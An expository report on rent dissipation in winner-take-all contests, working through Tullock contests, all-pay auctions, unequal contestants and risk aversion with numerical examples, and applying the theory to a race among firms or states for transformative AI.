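# Rent dissipation in winner-take-all contests for decisive technological advantage

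## What a winner-take-all contest is and how it can waste its prize

A winner-take-all contest is a competition for a single prize in which every contestant spends resources to compete but only one wins. Examples include firms lobbying for the same monopoly licence and companies racing for the same patent. Suppose two firms each spend 40 on lawyers, studies and staff time to win a licence worth 100. The winner comes out 60 ahead and the other firm loses 40. Together they have spent 80 to obtain a prize worth 100, so their combined gain is only 20. Economists call this loss of the prize's value rent dissipation. They developed the theory to study lobbying and trade restrictions, and some now apply it to the race for transformative AI, which is AI powerful enough to change the world economy and the balance of power between states about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

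A rent is a gain that goes to whoever holds a privileged position. Hillman and Long (2017), in *The social cost of contestable benefits*, call it a privileged benefit. If a firm would break even among competitors but earn 100 with the market to itself, its rent is 100. An outlay is what a contestant spends to improve its chance of winning, which it does not get back even if it wins. If two firms each spend 40 competing for this rent, their outlays total 80. The dissipation rate is the total expected outlay of all contestants divided by the value of the prize, here 80 / 100 = 0.8. At a rate of 1, called full dissipation, the contestants together spend as much as the prize is worth.

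Sensible firms enter such a contest because each looks at its own expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. With an even chance of winning, the licence has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 to each firm. After paying 40, each still expects to gain 10, which is better than staying out. The two firms would do much better to toss a coin for the licence and spend nothing, since each would then expect to gain 50, but a firm that trusts its rival to spend nothing is tempted to spend a little.

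That calculation values a gamble at its average payoff. A risk-neutral contestant does the same, and considers an even chance of 100 or nothing as good as a sure 50. Many people and firms are risk-averse and prefer the sure 50. Economists describe these preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each outcome is for the contestant. If utility is the square root of wealth, each further unit of wealth adds less utility than the one before, and an even chance of 100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as a sure 25. A firm with this utility function and a total wealth of 40 would stay out of the example's contest, even though the gamble is favourable on average. Staying out gives it a utility of √40, or about 6.3, while staking everything gives it an expected utility of 5.

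### From Tullock to Posner

Economic theory in the 1950s implied that monopoly was harmful, but economists measured hardly any harm. When a monopolist raises its price, customers who keep buying pay more, but the extra money goes to the monopolist's owners, so economists counted it as a transfer and not as a cost to society. They counted only the benefit lost by people who stop buying, which appears as a small triangle on the standard supply-and-demand diagram. Arnold Harberger estimated in 1954 that this triangle came to 0.07 per cent of national product in the United States. Gordon Tullock's 1967 article, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (reprinted in 2008), opens with Robert Mundell's warning that, if such figures held up, someone would conclude that economics "has ceased to be important."

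Tullock looked at the transfer instead of the triangle. His later account, *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (Tullock 2003), gives the example of a firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 if its competitors left the industry, and that can force them out by investing $99. The firm will invest, and proper accounts will then show a profit of $1. A statistician who looks for monopoly in profits will find almost nothing, although the firm spent $99 to secure its position. Theft works the same way. The stolen money merely changes hands, but thieves put time and tools into stealing and their victims put money into locks. Hillman and Long point out that the thieves have used up their resources before anyone knows which of them will succeed.

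By Tullock's account, the *American Economic Review* and the *Southern Economic Journal* rejected the article as wrong, and George Stigler turned it down for the *Journal of Political Economy* because its ideas were already well known. The then obscure *Western Economic Journal* accepted it and added the word "theft" to the title. *The Cost of Transfers* (Tullock 1971) extended the argument to charity, bargaining, government redistribution and war. Wherever a transfer is possible, some people will spend resources to get it and others to prevent it.

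Anne Krueger coined the term "rent seeking" in 1974, in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, to describe competition for import licences. Where a government caps imports, a licence lets its holder buy at the world price and sell at a higher price at home. Some governments gave out licences in proportion to factory capacity, so a firm could profit by building plant that it would leave idle. In Krueger's model, people leave farming to seek licences until the average income of everyone in the import trade, with and without a licence, has fallen to the farm wage. Suppose that 100 licensed traders take in 30 each while a farm worker earns 20, so that the rent is 100 × 10 = 1,000. People keep joining the trade until 150 are competing for the same 3,000, an average of 20 each. The 50 who end up without a licence could have produced 50 × 20 = 1,000 on the farms, so the lost output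 equals the rent.

The result assumes that people are risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average payoff, as Krueger notes of her equation. She also estimated the rents at 7.3 per cent of national income for India in 1964, and about 15 per cent of national product for Turkish import licences in 1968. These figures are the values of the prizes, and they measure waste only if people actually compete for them. Krueger states this condition, but later writers sometimes omit it. For example, Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, says she suggested that India wasted the 7 per cent.

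Richard Posner made full dissipation an explicit assumption in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, a 1974 working paper published as an article the following year. He supposed that anyone can compete to become a monopolist, so the expected profit from trying is zero, and that the cost of trying does not rise as more firms try. In his example, ten risk-neutral firms have equal chances of winning a monopoly worth $1 million, and each spends $100,000. The winner gains $900,000 and the nine losers together lose $900,000, so the firms' total spending equals the value of the monopoly. Posner thought nobody had noticed this cost because most of it goes into failed lobbying campaigns and rejected applications. The assumption was also convenient because it let economists estimate the waste from monopoly profit without measuring what firms spent on lobbying. Posner used it to put the cost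 of public regulation in the United States at perhaps 2 per cent of national product, an estimate he called crude.

### Why the assumption needed a game

Posner's ten firms break even on average when each spends $100,000, but a firm might still do better by spending more or less. That depends on how spending changes the chance of winning, which his example doesn't specify. If the monopoly goes to the highest spender, a firm can raise its chance of winning from one in ten to certainty by spending one more dollar. If the winner is drawn at random regardless of spending, each firm does best to spend nothing. Tollison reads the example as a lottery in which each firm's chance of winning is proportional to its spending. Under that rule, the ten firms would together spend somewhat less than the full $1 million.

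The assumption of free entry is the other weak point. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, observe that special knowledge, political connections or an incumbent's head start can restrict a contest to a handful of participants. They note that Franklin Fisher had criticized the Tullock, Krueger and Posner tradition partly on this ground in 1985. With few contenders, expected profit need not fall to zero. One has to model the contest as a game, with specified players, possible outlays and a rule for picking the winner, and then look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

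Hillman and Samet did this for contests that the highest spender wins. They found that risk-neutral contenders together spend the full value of the prize on average, even when there are only two of them, and that risk aversion lowers the total. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) covers contests that two players fight as a sequence of battles, such as a best-of-seven series, and proves that such a contest never dissipates the whole rent so long as some finite run of battles can settle it. Posner's full dissipation therefore depends on the contest's rules and is not a general law, least of all where there are few contestants.

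### Money that changes hands and resources that disappear

Suppose the two firms in the opening example each give their 40 to an official as a bribe. Each firm loses as much as before, but the official now has 80 and society has lost nothing yet. Tollison therefore leaves bribes out of the cost of rent seeking. An hour of a lawyer's time is different, because it is used up and the lawyer could have spent it on something useful. Only resources that are used up count as dissipation, so a dissipation rate measures waste only if its numerator excludes transfers.

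Krueger and Posner both argue that a bribe creates a second contest, for the job of the person who receives it. If officials are known to make money from licences, more people will take degrees they would not otherwise have taken, and wait unemployed for a government post. Whether 80 in bribes is harmless therefore depends on how hard people compete for the jobs that attract bribes.

Posner's discussion of television licences illustrates the distinction. At the time, American regulators awarded a licence to the applicant who made the best case in a formal hearing, and rival applicants spent heavily on those hearings. An auction would replace that spending with a payment to the public, so even if the winner paid just as much, the money would be transferred rather than used up.

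Some spending in a contest is only partly wasted. Where regulators kept air fares high, airlines competed for passengers by improving service until the extra profit was gone. Passengers benefited from the better service, but by less than it cost to provide. Posner also notes that if contestants bid up the price of scarce inputs, part of their spending is a transfer to suppliers, who receive it as rent.

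### The same parts in a race for transformative AI

The contestants in an AI race may be firms, states or factions. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three frontier AI companies competing for commercial leadership. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms but note that the players could also be nation states such as the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or pause. Factions are groups with different goals for the future, and they need not correspond to companies or countries. Two groups inside one government, for example, could compete for the same system. In all these cases there are few contestants and entry is expensive, so Posner's argument that free entry leads to full dissipation does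 not apply, and any claim about how much the contestants will spend has to come from a game-theoretic model.

Contestants spend money, among other things, and much of it buys compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI development runs on). In Gan's model, a lab divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes its models more capable, and research that makes them safer, so more capability research leaves less compute for the other two combined. In his illustrative scenario, a lab at full speed uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers.

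Contestants can also use up time and sacrifice safety in trying to win. A lab that skips three months of testing to stay ahead raises both its chance of winning and the chance of disaster. The 40 that the lobbying firm spent was its own money, but in Gan's model a catastrophe at any one lab destroys what every lab stood to gain, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a disaster permanently ends all firms' profits. Part of the harm from taking such risks falls on rivals and on people who never entered the contest.

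For a firm, the prize may be only leadership in a very large market. For states and factions, the prize usually discussed is a decisive advantage, a technological lead large enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects statements of the view that AI could provide such an advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could plausibly be decisive if AI progress becomes fast enough, and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. International relations are currently anarchic, meaning that no authority stands above states, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that a decisive advantage would replace this anarchy with a hierarchy.

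That definition depends heavily on the word "lastingly." RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes a first mover's temporary gains from a lead that reinforces itself, and only a self-reinforcing lead would make the race winner-take-all. The premise that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage is disputed, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* itself cites challenges to it.

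If the lead lasted, the prize could extend well beyond Earth. The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. It is finite, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, but it is vastly larger than anything people have fought over. A faction that controlled the most advanced AI while its civilisation spread outwards might decide how nearly all of it is used.

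A contestant's stake is how much more winning is worth to it than losing, which may be less than the whole endowment. In the licence example the loser gets nothing, but someone who loses an AI race may still live in a world they consider fairly good. The loser's share is the value to a contestant of a rival winning without catastrophe, as a fraction of the value of winning. If winning is worth 100 and the loser's share is 0.7, the stake is 100 − 70 = 30, and a risk-neutral contestant has no reason to spend more than 30 on moving from certain defeat to certain victory. A contestant that expects a rival to use the future for something worthless has a loser's share near zero and a stake of nearly the full 100.

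Headline spending on AI is a poor measure of dissipation, for the same reasons that apply to bribes and air fares. When a lab pays 40 for chips that took 25 worth of labour, energy and materials to make, the other 15 is a transfer to the chipmaker and its suppliers. Compute that serves paying customers produces something they want. Even capability research may produce a useful model whichever lab comes first, and Tollison, following James Buchanan, does not count ordinary competition to create new products as rent seeking. The waste is what contestants use up only to get ahead of one another, such as a training run that duplicates a rival's, plus any safety they give up to be early.

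## How much risk-neutral contestants spend

Posner's example lacked a rule for turning outlays into chances of winning. Tullock proposed what became the standard rule in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980, reprinted in 2001). He opens the essay by disputing the assumption, made in most of the papers published alongside it, that contestants spend the entire rent. He objected that average cost and marginal cost need not be equal, and his rule can be used to calculate how much this affects spending.

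### The Tullock contest

In a Tullock contest, an outlay of x counts as x^r units of effort, and a contestant's chance of winning is its share of everyone's effort:

chance of winning = x^r / (x^r + S)

Here S is the sum of the rivals' outlays, each raised to the power r. If nobody spends anything, all contestants have the same chance of winning. The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness. At r = 0 spending makes no difference, and at r = 1 each unit spent works like a lottery ticket. Suppose a firm outspends its only rival by 10 per cent. Its chance of winning is 52 per cent if r = 1, 55 per cent if r = 2, 72 per cent if r = 10 and 99 per cent if r = 50. As r grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, which the highest spender wins for certain.

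The formula has some theoretical support. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón reports a proof by Skaperdas that no other rule has all of the following properties. Anyone who spends something has some chance of winning. Spending more raises one's own chance and lowers everyone else's. The chances don't depend on who the contestants are, what people outside the contest spend, or whether spending is counted in dollars or cents. If one contestant drops out, the relative chances of the others stay the same. Corchón finds this last property debatable and gives a sports league as a counterexample. Team 1 beats team 2 overall, team 2 beats team 3, and team 1's results against team 3 vary. With team 3 in the league, team 1 wins the title half the time, and without team 3 it always wins. He also notes that other economists have derived versions of the formula from models of patent races and innovation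 tournaments, which makes it more plausible for research contests than it would be if it rested only on lobbying examples.

A risk-neutral contestant chooses x to make its expected gain, V·x^r/(x^r + S) − x, as large as possible, where V is the value of the prize. One more unit of outlay costs 1. It raises expected winnings by

V · r · x^(r−1) · S / (x^r + S)²

The contestant should spend more while this is above 1 and less when it is below 1, so at the best outlay it equals 1. Economists call this the first-order condition. If n identical contestants all spend x, each faces rival effort of S = (n − 1)x^r, and total effort is n·x^r. After substituting these into the condition, most of the powers of x cancel:

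r(n − 1)V / (n²x) = 1, so x = r(n − 1)V / n²

The n contestants together spend r(n − 1)V/n, so the dissipation rate, or the share of the prize V that they spend, is r(n − 1)/n. Corchón shows that this is the only equilibrium when r is at most 1.

When two firms compete for a licence worth 100 and r = 1, the formula gives spending of 25 each. If both spend 25, each expects a profit of 50 − 25 = 25. If one firm spent 40 while its rival still spent 25, it would win 61.5 per cent of the time and expect 61.5 − 40 = 21.5. If it spent 15 instead, it would expect 37.5 − 15 = 22.5. The firms in the report's opening example spent 40 each, which is more than the equilibrium amount for r = 1 but equals it for r = 1.6. If Posner's ten firms were in a lottery with r = 1, each would spend $90,000 and expect a profit of $10,000.

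Contestants spend less than the full prize for the same reason that a firm buying lottery tickets would stop early: each new ticket lowers the value of those it already holds. When two firms hold half the tickets each, half of what a new ticket wins comes out of the buyer's own earlier chances, so the last ticket is worth half as much as the average one. The firms stop buying when the last ticket is worth just its price, at which point the average ticket returns twice its price. With ten firms, each holding a tenth of the tickets, the average ticket returns 1.11 times its price. This is Tullock's gap between average and marginal returns, which shrinks as the number of contestants grows but never closes completely. Accordingly, Cornes and Hartley's *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests* (2008) treats (n − 1)/n as the largest share of the prize that n contestants will dissipate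 when effort has constant or diminishing returns, meaning r is at most 1.

Here are the dissipation rates for some other cases. Brackets mark figures that the formula gives where no such equilibrium exists, for reasons explained below.

| Contestants | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 100% | (133%) |
| 10 | 45% | 90% | (135%) | (180%) |

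Free entry restores much of Posner's result if entry costs are counted. With r = 1, each of n contestants expects to gain V/n² before entry costs. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and entry costs 4. A fifth entrant expects 100/25 = 4 and breaks even, while a sixth would expect 2.8 and lose money. The five entrants spend 80 on competing and 20 on entering, for a total of 100. If entry costs 20, only two contestants enter, spending 50 on competing and 40 on entering. If it costs 30, a second firm would expect only 25 from competing, so it stays out and the first takes the prize almost unopposed. Full dissipation through free entry thus depends on entry being cheap relative to the prize. Hillman and Samet discuss a version by Higgins, Shughart and Tollison in which firms decide at random whether to pay the entry cost and dissipation is complete on average.

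### Where the formula stops working

At the outlay the formula gives, each contestant expects to gain

V/n − r(n − 1)V/n² = (V/n) · (1 − r(n − 1)/n)

A contestant's expected payoff is negative if r is greater than n/(n − 1), and then the contestant would do better to spend nothing. The limit is 2 for two contestants, 1.5 for three and 1.11 for ten. The dissipation rate reaches 100 per cent at the same limit.

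It is enough to compare the formula's outlay with an outlay of zero. When r is above 1, a very small outlay buys almost no chance of winning, so the expected gain is negative at first. As the outlay rises, the expected gain climbs to a peak at the outlay given by the formula, then falls.

With three or more contestants, some may drop out above the limit. Suppose there are three contestants, a prize of 100 and r = 1.8. Under the formula, each would spend 40 and have an expected loss of 6.7. But it is an equilibrium for two of them to spend 45 each and the third to spend nothing. If the third also spent 45, it would win a third of the time and lose 11.7 on average, and any other positive outlay would also bring an expected loss. Total spending is then 90, the same as in a contest between two.

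Above r = 2 this doesn't help, because even two contestants would lose money at the formula's outlay. If r = 3, the formula gives 75 each, so each would expect to lose 75 − 50 = 25. If one quits, the other will want to cut its outlay to almost nothing, since it will win anyway, but then the first will want to return. No pair of fixed outlays is stable, so each contestant has to make its outlay unpredictable. The simplest case to solve is the extreme one, the all-pay auction.

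### The all-pay auction

Hillman and Samet first rule out fixed outlays for any number of contestants, because some contestant would always gain by changing its outlay. A contestant that spends something, but less than the highest spender, loses its money and would do better to spend nothing. So everyone who spends anything must spend the same amount. If only one contestant spends, it could spend slightly less and still win. If several tie, any one of them would gain by spending slightly more and winning outright. If nobody spends anything, any contestant could win the prize by spending a dollar.

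The equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, which means that each contestant draws its outlay at random from a distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that a contestant spends x or less. Someone who spends x beats one rival with probability F(x) and all n − 1 rivals with probability F(x)^(n−1), so it expects to gain

V · F(x)^(n−1) − x

Contestants randomise only over outlays that do equally well, so this expression must have the same value at every outlay in use. That value turns out to be zero. No single outlay can have a positive probability, since rivals would then gain by spending just above it. The lowest outlay in use must be zero, because whoever spends the least always loses and would rather lose nothing. A contestant who spends nothing gains nothing, so every other outlay in use must also give an expected gain of zero. Setting the expression to zero and solving for F gives

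F(x) = (x/V)^(1/(n−1)), for x between 0 and V

With two contestants the exponent is 1, so for a prize of 100 each is equally likely to spend any amount from 0 to 100. With more contestants the distribution becomes very lopsided. With ten, each has a 50 per cent chance of spending less than 0.2 and a 7 per cent chance of spending more than 50. Most of them would spend very little, while one or two would spend heavily.

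Someone always wins the prize, so the contestants' expected gains add up to V minus their expected total outlay. Each expected gain is zero, so the expected total outlay is V, or V/n per contestant. This holds for any n of two or more, whereas in a Tullock contest with r = 1, two contestants together spend only half the prize's value.

Total spending is the same on average in equilibria where some contestants sit out. If two of three contestants each spend between 0 and 100 at random, the third could spend 50, but it would beat both of them only a quarter of the time and lose 25 on average. It therefore stays out, and the other two still spend an average of 100 between them. Hillman and Samet find that dissipation is also complete on average in a war of attrition, a contest won by whoever holds out longest. There the winner can stop paying as soon as its last rival gives up, and a contestant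 may pay more than the prize is worth, which never happens in the all-pay auction.

A firm's budget may look random to its rivals because it depends on things they can't observe. This is a more natural reading of the equilibrium than firms literally choosing their budgets at random, which is doubtful. In Hillman and Samet's account, contestants can hope to win only if they behave differently from the others. The equilibrium requires that rivals can't see an outlay and react to it before committing their own.

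### Can contestants spend more than the prize is worth?

In any one all-pay auction, the contestants can together spend more than the prize is worth. Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 100 and spend 70 and 60. The winner gains 30, the loser loses 60, and together they have spent 130. Total spending exceeds the prize half the time, because for every pair of outlays that adds up to more than 100, there is an equally likely pair that falls short by the same amount, found by subtracting each outlay from 100 (here 30 and 40). The total can be anything from 0 to 200 and averages 100. When it exceeds 100, it averages 133.

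In *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, Baye, Kovenock and De Vries calculated that total spending exceeds the prize in 50 per cent of all-pay auctions with two contestants, and that this share falls to 44 per cent as the number of contestants grows without limit. A historian who studied only the most extravagant contests could therefore find many in which the parties together spent more than the prize was worth, even though none of them had miscalculated.

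Tullock's 1980 essay included examples in which the first-order condition gives a total above the value of the prize, such as the 150 that two contestants would spend at r = 3. He thought rational calculation might lead to such totals, though he recognised that they were hard to reconcile with the idea of an equilibrium. According to Baye and colleagues, the *Journal of Political Economy* rejected the essay on the ground that a competitive market could not produce such results. Tullock wrote in 1989 that he had "astonished" himself with them. When students who played the game with r = 3 did not overspend on average, he concluded that they had not understood it.

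For a while, other economists dealt with the problem by changing the game. Some let contestants move in turn, some added a first stage in which contestants decide whether to enter, and one let the politician who awards the prize choose r. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, solved the original game for two players and proved that the expected total outlay can't exceed the value of the prize, V, in any equilibrium. Their proof uses the fact that a contestant can avoid any loss by spending nothing, so neither contestant's expected gain is negative in equilibrium. The two expected gains add up to V minus the expected total outlay, so that outlay is at most V.

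The proof seems to me decisive about equilibrium in Tullock's game.

The figure of 150 at r = 3 comes from solving the first-order condition without checking whether contestants would rather stay out. Tullock acknowledged in 1984 that the figure might arise because the conditions for a maximum fail.

Contestants' behaviour at r = 3 is clearest when they can only spend whole units. If the prize is worth 3 units, the equilibrium is to spend 0 with probability 1/7, 1 with probability 3/7 and 2 with probability 3/7. Each contestant then spends 9/7 on average, so the two together spend 18/7, or 86 per cent of the prize. Baye and colleagues also prove that for any finite r above 2 and a prize worth Q units, with Q greater than 2, the dissipation rate in a symmetric equilibrium is at least 1 − 2/Q, which is 97.5 per cent for a prize of 80 units. The version that Baye, Kovenock and de Vries published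 in 1994 states that dissipation is complete when contestants can spend any amount. Two contestants therefore dissipate r/2 of the prize up to r = 2 and all of it from there on, so a contest can be far from a true all-pay auction and still be as wasteful.

Ewerhart (2015), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, shows that for finite r above 2, contestants choose among infinitely many separate amounts that cluster near zero. They never spend an amount between these, because it would cost more than it brings in. Ewerhart also finds that for some values of r, total spending exceeds the prize more often than in the all-pay auction, although average total spending does not exceed the prize.

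The ceiling of 100 per cent holds only if staying out costs nothing. Hillman and Samet mention a model by Appelbaum and Katz in which the contestants supply the prize themselves, so they spend partly to avoid paying for someone else's victory. In a simple version, two firms compete in an all-pay auction and the loser must hand the winner 100. Winning is 200 better than losing. Each firm spends 100 on average, so together they spend twice the amount that changes hands. Neither can avoid a loss by spending nothing, because it would then lose 100 for certain. Measured against the difference of 200 between winning and losing, dissipation is still 100 per cent.

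This result also depends on contestants caring about their own gain rather than how they compare with others. Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2001), in *Evolutionary Rent-Seeking*, derive what they call an overdissipation law for behaviour that survives evolutionary selection. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* explains that survival in a finite population depends on relative performance, so a contestant can benefit from an outlay that hurts itself if it hurts its rivals more. Suppose two contestants with r = 1.5 each try to maximise their lead over the other. Each spends 75 on a prize of 100, for a total of 150. If one dropped out, it would save its 75, but its rival would win the prize for a net gain of 25, leaving it 25 behind. States that care mainly about relative power might reason this way.

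*Overconfidence in Tullock contests* (2025) finds that overconfidence can also push total spending above the value of the prize, but that its effect depends on the number of contestants. Suppose ten contestants compete for 100 with r = 1, and each wrongly believes that its own outlay counts three times as much as anyone else's. Each spends 18.75, thinking it has a 25 per cent chance of winning when its real chance is 10 per cent, and the total is 187.5. With two contestants, the same mistake lowers the total from 50 to 37.5, because each thinks it is already likely to win and sees little point in spending more. Overconfidence therefore raises spending most in crowded contests, where each contestant expects to lose even though it overestimates its chances.

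### Unequal contestants and minimum outlays

So far every contestant has valued the prize equally. Suppose instead that two firms compete in an all-pay auction for a licence worth 100 to firm A and only 50 to firm B. B will never spend more than 50, so A never needs to either. A can guarantee a win by spending 50, which leaves it a gain of 50. In equilibrium, A gains 50 on average and B gains nothing.

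These two facts determine how each firm spends. For B to be indifferent among spending amounts x between 0 and 50, A's distribution must satisfy 50·F(x) − x = 0, so F(x) = x/50. A is therefore equally likely to spend any amount up to 50, and averages 25. For A to be indifferent, B's distribution must satisfy 100·F(x) − x = 50, so F(x) = (50 + x)/100, which is 0.5 at x = 0. B therefore spends nothing half the time and is otherwise equally likely to spend any amount up to 50, for an average of 12.5. Expected total spending is 25 + 12.5 = 37.5.

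If the licence were worth 50 to both firms, they would spend 50 in total. Doubling its value to A, to 100, lowers the total because B often gives up, while A still has no reason to spend more than 50. If the licence were worth 1,000 to A, the total would fall further, to about 26. Dickson and colleagues (2020) credit Hillman and Riley (1989) with this explanation for low spending. The contest is wasteful in another way, however, because the licence sometimes goes to the firm that values it less, a point also made in a 2010 summary of Konrad's *Strategy in Contests*. When the licence is worth 100 to A, B wins a quarter of the time.

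Inequality has a milder effect in a Tullock contest with r = 1, where the firms would spend 22.2 and 11.1, or 33.3 in total, compared with 50 if the licence were worth 100 to both. An advantage in ability works much like a difference in valuation. If both firms value the licence at 100 but B has to pay twice as much as A for the same effort, each spends 25 on average in the all-pay auction, and the dissipation rate is 50 per cent, compared with 100 per cent if their costs were equal.

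A group that shares a prize may also spend little on it. Suppose ten firms in an industry would each gain 10 from a tariff. The tariff is worth 100 to the group, but a firm that pays for lobbying gets only a tenth of the benefit. If two such industries compete for opposite policies in a Tullock contest with r = 1, they spend 5 in total, whereas two single firms with 100 each at stake would spend 50. *Public Goods, Rent Dissipation, and Candidate Competition*, a 1990 paper, shows that total dissipation stays below the average stake of the individual contenders when prizes are shared in this way. The saving disappears if the group can make its members contribute.

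Minimum outlays also reduce spending, but they don't make contestants better off. Suppose two firms in an all-pay auction for a prize worth 100 must each spend either nothing or at least 50. Hillman and Samet show that each firm stays out with probability (c/V)^(1/(n−1)), where c is the minimum outlay. In this example, that probability is one half. A firm that competes spends 75 on average, so the expected total for both firms is also 75. But both firms stay out a quarter of the time, and in this model nobody then receives the prize. The expected value of the prize awarded is therefore 75 as well, and the firms still gain nothing on average. As the number of contestants grows, expected total spending falls towards V − c, or 50 in this example. Whether society benefits depends on the prize, because if it is a harmful monopoly, it is good that sometimes nobody gets it.

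### When the total is close to the full value

When risk-neutral contestants have equal stakes and equal abilities, their total spending comes close to the value of the prize if there are many of them or if the contest is decisive enough. It reaches 90 per cent of the prize with ten contestants at a decisiveness of r = 1, five at r = 1.125, three at r = 1.35 and two at r = 1.8. At r = 1.8, a firm that spends twice as much as its only rival wins 78 per cent of the time.

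Equality between contestants matters more as contests become more decisive. In an all-pay auction between two contestants, expected total spending is at least 90 per cent of the higher valuation only if the lower valuation is at least 93 per cent as large. A claim that a few rivals will spend nearly as much as the prize is worth therefore needs evidence both that spending largely decides the winner and that the rivals are closely matched. Even then, the claim applies only to the average over many such contests, and it is weaker if the contestants are risk-averse or cannot afford to spend that much.

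## How risk aversion changes the outlay

In large contests, risk-averse contestants spend less than risk-neutral ones, by an amount that depends on the size of the prize relative to their wealth. In a contest between two equals, the difference is usually small, and risk-averse contestants can even spend more.

Hillman and Katz (1984), in *Risk-Averse Rent Seekers and the Social Cost of Monopoly Power*, studied how risk aversion affects spending because it bears on estimates of waste. They explain that most such estimates, including Posner's, inferred spending from monopoly profit and are too high if risk-averse contestants spend less than the prize is worth.

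Hillman and Katz's model has many identical contestants. Cornes and Hartley describe it as mostly competitive, with strategic questions left to an appendix. For a small prize, Hillman and Katz approximated the utility function by the first few terms of its Taylor series and derived a formula for the dissipation rate. For larger prizes, they calculated the rate numerically. Dissipation fell as risk aversion rose.

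Later papers describe the scope of this result differently. *Risk Aversion and Prudence in Contests* (Sahm, 2017) presents it as a finding about constant relative risk aversion, which means that contestants' willingness to gamble a given fraction of their wealth doesn't depend on how rich they are. Cornes and Hartley mention no such restriction, but they treat the formula as an approximation for small prizes. Both descriptions could be right, since a numerical calculation needs a specific utility function and Hillman and Katz may have chosen functions with constant relative risk aversion. Either way, the result covers large contests between identical contestants, and it doesn't establish that risk aversion always lowers spending.

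### The limit with many contestants

Cornes and Hartley replaced the approximation with an exact formula for very large contests. The reasoning is easiest to follow in a Tullock contest with r = 1. Let u(c) be a contestant's utility when it ends up c richer than it started, and let R be the prize. Suppose the others already spend X in total, and one more contestant considers adding a very small outlay e. This buys it a chance of about e/X of winning, which raises its expected utility by (e/X)·[u(R) − u(0)]. The outlay costs it e·u′(0), where u′(0) is the utility of one more unit of money at its starting wealth. Spending is worthwhile only if

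X < [u(R) − u(0)] / u′(0)

Cornes and Hartley call the right-hand side the contestant's dropout value. As the number of identical contestants grows, each one's outlay shrinks towards nothing and their total approaches the dropout value. Dividing by the prize gives the limit:

dissipation rate = [u(R) − u(0)] / [R·u′(0)]

The formula divides the average utility of a unit of the prize by the utility of a unit of money at the contestant's starting wealth. The rate is 1 for a risk-neutral contestant, which values every unit equally, and below 1 for a risk-averse contestant, which values the later units of the prize less than the money it spends.

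Suppose each contestant has a wealth of 100, the prize is 100, and utility is the square root of wealth. Winning raises utility from 10 to √200, or by 4.14. At a wealth of 100, one unit of money adds 1/(2√100) = 0.05 to utility. Winning is therefore worth 4.14/0.05 = 82.8 units of money, each valued at the contestant's present wealth. Once total spending reaches 82.8, no contestant gains by spending more, and the dissipation rate is 83 per cent.

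For a small prize the utility function is nearly a parabola, so u(R) is about u(0) + R·u′(0) + R²·u″(0)/2. Substituting this into the formula gives

dissipation rate ≈ 1 − aR/2, where a = −u″(0)/u′(0)

The number a is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra unit of money loses value as wealth rises. In the example, a is 0.005, so the approximation gives 75 per cent, which is noticeably too low. If the contestants had 1,000 each, the approximation would give 97.5 per cent, and the exact figure would be 97.6 per cent.

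The exact formula gives these limits for three utility functions with constant relative risk aversion. The coefficient of relative risk aversion equals *a* times wealth.

| Prize as a share of each contestant's wealth | Square root of wealth (coefficient ½) | Logarithm of wealth (coefficient 1) | Minus 1/wealth (coefficient 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 97.6% | 95.3% | 90.9% |
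| 50% | 89.9% | 81.1% | 66.7% |
| 100% | 82.8% | 69.3% | 50.0% |

A contestant that stands to gain 1 per cent of its wealth behaves almost as if risk-neutral. Fabella (1992), in *A note on the Tullock dissipation rate*, found that the dissipation rate under risk aversion approaches the risk-neutral rate as the prize shrinks. Hillman and Katz's correction is therefore small for a large company seeking one licence among many, but considerable for a contestant whose wealth depends on winning. When the prize is many times larger than the contestants' wealth, the result depends heavily on the assumed utility function.

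Cornes and Hartley prove that when there are enough identical contestants, they dissipate less of the prize if they are more risk-averse at every level of wealth. Long and Vousden (1987) reach a similar conclusion for rents that contestants divide among themselves, such as import quota licences. They add that sufficiently risk-averse contestants may each lobby less when the rent is larger.

### Why a cautious contestant might spend more

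Risk aversion can affect a contestant's outlay in two opposing ways. Spending on a contest means giving up sure money for a chance of a prize, which makes a risk-averse contestant inclined to spend less. But spending also makes losing less likely, and a risk-averse contestant may well spend more for that reason. Sahm calls these the gambling effect and the self-protection effect, citing a 1995 paper by Skaperdas and Gan for the distinction.

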